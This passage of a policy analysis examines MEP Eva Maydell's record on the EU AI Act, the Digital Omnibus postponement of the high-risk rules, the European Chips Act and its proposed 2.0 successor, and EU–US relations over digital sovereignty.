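After Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Maydell told Nover, in *How to govern the unknown*, that legislators regulating the unknown should keep to principles and avoid "over-prescription" where possible. She said guidance for businesses in the following months would be key to the Act's success, and she hoped the EU would now cut red tape and remove conflicts between its digital laws.

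The drawback of this approach is that a company has to wait for standards and guidance before it can act on a general principle. With a detailed rule it could start work right away, even though such rules can be clumsy or out of date.

In July 2025, about 50 European business leaders asked for a two-year delay to the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The code of practice for general-purpose models, due in early May, had still not appeared, although the rules it was meant to explain would apply from 2 August. The code came out later that month, and the EU kept the August date.

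Maydell gave her own account of the problem in an interview with the Bulgarian news agency BTA, *Bulgaria Has Everything to Start Creating AI models for Businesses*. The page is undated, but BTA probably published it on 26 or 27 November 2025, about a week after the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Its item number comes shortly after that of BTA's *People Fill Central Sofia during Protest against 2026 State Budget Bill* (2025), which covers the evening of 26 November.

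She said the biggest difficulty was companies' readiness for the high-risk rules, and that companies asked every day for a delay to at least part of the law. She blamed the Commission for failing to provide "sufficient and timely guidance", and said people had come to think the EU meant to halt AI when it had meant to build trust. Member states were late too. By her count, only two or three had passed the necessary legislation, and another five had drafts.

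She also reassured smaller businesses that requirements for lower-risk AI were much lighter, and that a company could use AI to make its production more efficient without facing very strict rules. This is usually true, but it depends on what the company uses the AI for. A factory that uses AI to schedule its machines faces few requirements, but if it uses AI to assign shifts according to each worker's past performance, the system is high-risk under the final Act. In her 2022 draft, Maydell had deleted "task allocation" from a recital on high-risk employment systems, but the Act still covers it when the system relies on a worker's behaviour or personal traits.

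In a second interview, BTA's *Aim of EU's Digital Regulations Not Fines but Compliance*, from about January 2026, she said the EU fines technology companies to make them follow its rules, not "as a form of tariffs or taxes". She added that Europe could not yet build models on the scale of ChatGPT on its own, but that this was not necessarily a problem if its traditional industries modernised. If she is right, most European companies, like the start-up in Varna, will build on models that others control. They would then have more to gain from duties on the developers than she acknowledged in 2022.

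### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Two MEPs other than Maydell led Parliament's work on it: Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains opinions from the culture and legal committees and a letter from the transport committee, but nothing from Maydell's Industry Committee. In the November interview, Maydell predicted a decision to postpone part of the Act. Her complaints about guidance suggest some sympathy for a delay, but Kokalari's arguments are not evidence of Maydell's position.

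Parliament wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the lead committees adopted their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full chamber followed in March 2026 by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the law that followed in July delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products.

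The trade association DigitalEurope argued for delay in its *AI omnibus* (2026). Its reasons were much the same as those the legislators later gave, and it concluded that companies could not realistically comply in time. Kokalari argued that companies needed to know whether they were high-risk at all. This matters a lot for a small company, which may have to pay twice if it hires consultants to interpret a vague requirement and the eventual standard requires something different.

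Opponents pointed to the people the rules would protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025) that the Commission's wider package amounted to "deregulate to accelerate". Norwood warned that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing that a model was involved.

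The delay will also have effects after 2027, because Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in autumn 2027 could therefore rank applicants for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, and the postponement gave companies 16 more months to sell such programs.

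Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticised the amendments from the other direction, arguing that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU had merely postponed the difficult requirements.

Some delay was justified, because it is unfair to fine a company for missing a target that the authorities have not defined. But the EU could have postponed the rules and still required programs sold in the meantime to comply once the standards were ready. Instead, job applicants and borrowers bear much of the burden of a delay that the standards bodies, the Commission and the member states caused.

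## What does she want for chips, economic security and relations with the United States?

Maydell wants Europe to make more chips and the EU to put more money into research instead of relying on subsidies for a few big factories. She has also argued that the EU should write technology rules together with other democracies. The Chips Act partly met her requests, though Europe will almost certainly miss its production target. Cooperation with the United States has become harder since 2025 because Washington has been pressing the EU to weaken its digital laws.

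### How the Chips Act works

During the pandemic, a shortage of semiconductors disrupted the car, energy, healthcare and consumer electronics industries. The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, and it entered into force in September 2023. Lotito, in *The European Chips Act*, a July 2026 briefing from Parliament's research service, describes its three parts:

- **Research.** The EU pays for pilot lines, where engineers try out new ways of making chips before a factory adopts them. It also funds a shared online design platform, a network of advice centres and investment in start-ups.
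- **Factories.** Governments may subsidise plants that are the first of their kind in Europe. The Commission has to approve the aid, but the member state pays it.
- **Monitoring and crises.** The Commission and the member states watch the supply of chips through a European Semiconductor Board. In a crisis, the Commission can order certain factories to serve critical sectors first.

The EU's own budget for the Chips Act was €3.3 billion. The Commission's figure of €43 billion in investment also includes national and private money. The target was to roughly double Europe's share of world chip production by value, to 20 per cent in 2030.

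Dan Nica, a Romanian Social Democrat, was Parliament's rapporteur on the Chips Act, and Maydell negotiated for the EPP. She was also Parliament's rapporteur on a separate regulation for the Chips Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership that runs most of the Act's research part. Under the EU treaties, the Council decides on such partnerships and only has to consult Parliament. Parliament had an equal say on the Chips Act, so Maydell probably had more influence as the EPP's negotiator than as a rapporteur.

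### What she asked for, and what happened

When the Industry Committee adopted its negotiating position, the EPP Group (2023) quoted Maydell as saying that her side had fought for a law that "delivers more than public subsidies". After Parliament and the Council reached a deal that April, European Interest reported her view that the Act could not be a "one-trick pony" that gave short-term subsidies to a few favoured companies.

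This worry was sensible, because chip factories cost billions and a government can easily subsidise a company that would have built the plant anyway. The Act contains more than subsidies, but so did the Commission's proposal, so it is hard to say how much she changed. Most of the money still went into factories. By late 2025 the Commission had approved aid for 11 projects, worth more than €32 billion in public and private investment, or about ten times the EU's own budget for the Act.

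She also wanted a larger role for researchers and industry, and researchers did well. The EU set up five pilot lines, and 89 per cent of respondents to the Commission's public consultation thought the research part was at least partly meeting its aims. Fewer, 59 per cent, thought the pilot lines were helping to move inventions into factories. Among research organisations the figure was 77 per cent, but they have an obvious interest in the pilot lines, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. SEMI, a chip industry trade association, complains that companies still have to pay to adapt the results to their own equipment.

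Industry got less than Maydell had promised. A group of companies that advises the Commission found that industry was too little involved in the Semiconductor Board's strategic discussions, and another trade association, ESIA, called its advisory role weak.

She wanted to help member states "both big and small", but the design of the law made this difficult. If national governments pay the subsidies, Bulgaria has to compete with Germany's budget. Two older state aid schemes for microelectronics, which run alongside the Chips Act, have supported 98 projects in 14 member states, so nearly half of EU countries have no project under either scheme. The advice centres are easier to spread across the EU, but they are a poor substitute for factories.

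Maydell argued for more chip packaging in Europe before the Chips Act was final. Packaging means cutting chips out of a silicon wafer after a factory has printed circuits onto it, then connecting and enclosing them. Advanced packaging places several chips very close together, which makes them faster and saves energy. According to James, in *IPC, European Parliament Work to Bolster European Chips Act*, Maydell told an electronics trade association that Europe had only 5 per cent of the world's packaging capacity and needed more. The association's members stood to gain from such a policy, but she was right about the gap. The final Act included packaging among its objectives, but EPRS's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), another briefing from Parliament's research service, lists it among the things that the Act neglected in favour of building huge factories.

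Maydell also said that the EPP had put preventing shortages ahead of "late and heavy-handed interventionist measures". Prevention is usually cheaper, but it depends on knowing where a shortage is likely to start. The authorities still mostly track chip manufacturers and customs data, and know much less about materials, equipment, distributors and the companies that use the chips. If a supplier of a speciality chemical stopped deliveries, the authorities might find out only when the factories did. The interventionist measures weren't ready either when the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, examined them for its 2025 report.

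She also said the budget "continues to disappoint", especially for research. There is some evidence for her view, since a €300 million allocation for start-ups ran out within two years. But that only shows that companies wanted the money. The Commission didn't check whether funded companies did better than similar ones that were turned down.

### Why Europe will miss the 20 per cent target

The Commission's evaluation of the Act includes a projection that Europe's manufacturing capacity will grow by 38 per cent by 2030. But world capacity will grow about as fast, so Europe's share will stay at roughly 8 per cent. To have a fifth of world capacity in 2030, Europe would need to multiply its own by about three and a half.

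Capacity is an imperfect guide to progress towards the target, because it counts cheap and expensive chips equally. But the auditors also looked at revenue and were hardly more hopeful, concluding that the strategy was "very unlikely to be sufficient". In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration calling the target "unrealistic and too broad".

The Commission has told members of Parliament that European production should more than double by 2030. But EPRS cites an industry forecast that the world market will grow by 90 per cent in 2026 alone, so Europe could double its sales and still lose market share.

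Blaming Maydell for this would be unfair, because she warned in January 2023 that "our funds must also match our ambitions", and the auditors' pessimism rested partly on the level of investment. But more money might not have been enough. A chip factory also needs customers, and Europe's strategic industries buy too few of the most advanced chips to justify a very expensive plant. In her statements on the negotiating position and the final deal, Maydell talked about funding, research and supply, but not about who would buy the chips.

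She also called the effort "a race against a ticking clock". The auditors thought haste was part of the problem. The Commission had proposed the Act without a full impact assessment or a public consultation, and without evaluating why its 2013 chip strategy had failed. The Commission made that decision before she started negotiating, but it is a good reason to be wary of arguments from urgency.

The Chips Act may still have partly succeeded. The Commission estimates that annual investment in European chips is now about five times what it was before the Act. But most of the new factories have not started production, and Lotito rightly criticises the Commission for treating the fact that it has only two years of evidence as a marginal limitation. It is too early to say whether the factories were worth the money, but they won't get Europe to its 20 per cent target by 2030.

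### Chips Act 2.0

The Commission proposed a replacement on 3 June 2026. It would keep the three parts but change a good deal inside them:

- Public buyers and industrial users would coordinate their orders, so that European factories have more customers.
- Subsidies for first-of-a-kind plants would explicitly cover chip design, materials, equipment, circuit boards and advanced packaging.
- Companies would get permits faster, through a single application.
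- Authorities would monitor the whole supply chain and could gather information before a crisis starts.

van Gerven (2026), in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*, adds that the Commission wants to invest directly in large cross-border projects, and hopes for €120 billion of public and private money in total.

Much of this resembles what Maydell wanted in 2023, most clearly the change on packaging. Direct EU investment could also help smaller countries, because a project in Bulgaria would depend less on what the Bulgarian government could afford. According to EPRS's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), the Commission expects small companies to benefit significantly from the extra demand. She would presumably like that too, though this is a guess from her earlier positions.

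The emphasis on demand is new, and the evidence for it is rather thin. Only seven companies answered the Commission's survey of industrial users, and the Commission's evaluation contains no systematic estimate of how many chips of each kind Europe will need. The EU risks organising customers for the wrong chips. EPRS expects AI-related chips to make up more than 70 per cent of the world market by 2030, while Europe is strongest in power electronics, sensors and other mainstream chips.

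The member states suggested that Europe should lead at a few points in the supply chain that other countries can't do without, which is a better aim than a share of the world market. Europe already leads in lithography systems, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. A country that needs those machines has a reason to keep selling chips to Europe, even if Europe makes only 8 per cent of the world's chips.

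Parliament has referred the proposal to the Industry Committee. Maydell is the EPP's vice-coordinator there, so she will have a vote and some say in the group's position whether or not she negotiates the proposal.

### Democracies and rivals

In her April 2022 article, Maydell wrote that digital policy "is as much politics as it is policy". She wanted legislators to consider how the AI Act would affect the EU's "important relationship to the United States" and how it could "mend or sever our relations to China". She argued that common digital rules could reduce mistrust "with our rivals" and "forge a new alliance with democracies around the world".

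She did not name the rivals. China is the obvious candidate, but the article allows for agreement with China and is milder than her later warning, with Axel Voss, about authoritarian states writing the rules for AI.

Her two aims don't fit together very well. China and the EU could agree on how to measure a medical AI system's accuracy, since both would gain from tests that everyone trusts. They are much less likely to agree on surveillance rules, and an alliance of democracies would exist partly to oppose China's approach to surveillance.

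The plan for democracies is more promising. If the EU and the US used the same definitions and tests, a small company could prepare its product once and sell it in both markets. Her support for the OECD's definition of AI was a practical step towards this. However, the plan depends on the US also wanting common rules.

Since 2025 that has been in doubt. The EU and the US made a trade deal that July, but it did little about digital issues. A few weeks later, as the Atlantic Council recounts, President Trump threatened more tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and laws he considered discriminatory. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration as tying Europe's military dependence to disputes over trade and technology. This makes it risky for the EU to defend its rules, because a dispute about online platforms can spread to defence.

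Maydell says EU fines are not tariffs in disguise, which answers one of the American complaints. That doesn't settle what the EU should do if Washington imposes tariffs anyway.

### The case for more autonomy

Those who want Europe to rely less on the US point to its current dependence on other countries. In June 2025 Maydell's committee adopted a report, summarised in the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, which found that the EU depends on non-EU countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software.

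The worry is that a foreign government could use this dependence as leverage. For example, the US government could order an American cloud company to stop serving Europe, cutting off a hospital in Sofia from the patient records it stores there. Microsoft took this possibility seriously enough to promise in April 2025 that it would challenge such an order in court and keep backup data in Switzerland. The promise offers some protection, but a court case takes time and the hospital would need its records immediately.

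The problem began before Trump returned to office. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to 17 EU countries, including Bulgaria. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

The Commission responded with the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on the same day as Chips Act 2.0. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the aim was to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030. The law would also define "sovereign" cloud and AI services and give public authorities criteria for buying them. Some companies, mostly from outside the EU, call this discriminatory.

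Maydell's group, the EPP, has adopted the language of sovereignty. Before a digital summit held by the group, its vice-chair Dolors Montserrat said that Europe must lead digital innovation, "not follow others". Maydell has been more relaxed. In her closest comment on the subject, she told BTA that the lack of a European ChatGPT need not be a problem if traditional industries modernised.

That answer works well for growth, because an American model can make a furniture factory more productive just as well as a European one can. But it is weak on security, because the factory's position changes completely if someone cuts off access to the model.

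Others take positions in between. Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe* that the US can't outcompete China by exploiting its allies' dependence and should instead offer them a stake in the technology. Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, wants the EU to pursue technological sovereignty in cooperation with the US. Both are close to Maydell's 2022 view, but Bosticco is advising Washington, and Europe can't count on Washington to take the advice.

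Europe should probably insist on European control for a short list of services, such as hospitals, power grids and defence, and buy whatever works best for the rest. A longer list would hurt the companies Maydell most wants to help. If Bulgarian ministries could buy only "sovereign" AI, a start-up in Varna that built its product on an American model might lose them as customers. Full European control would also be hard to achieve, because even if Europe builds the data centres itself, for the next few years it will have to fill most of them with chips that American companies designed.
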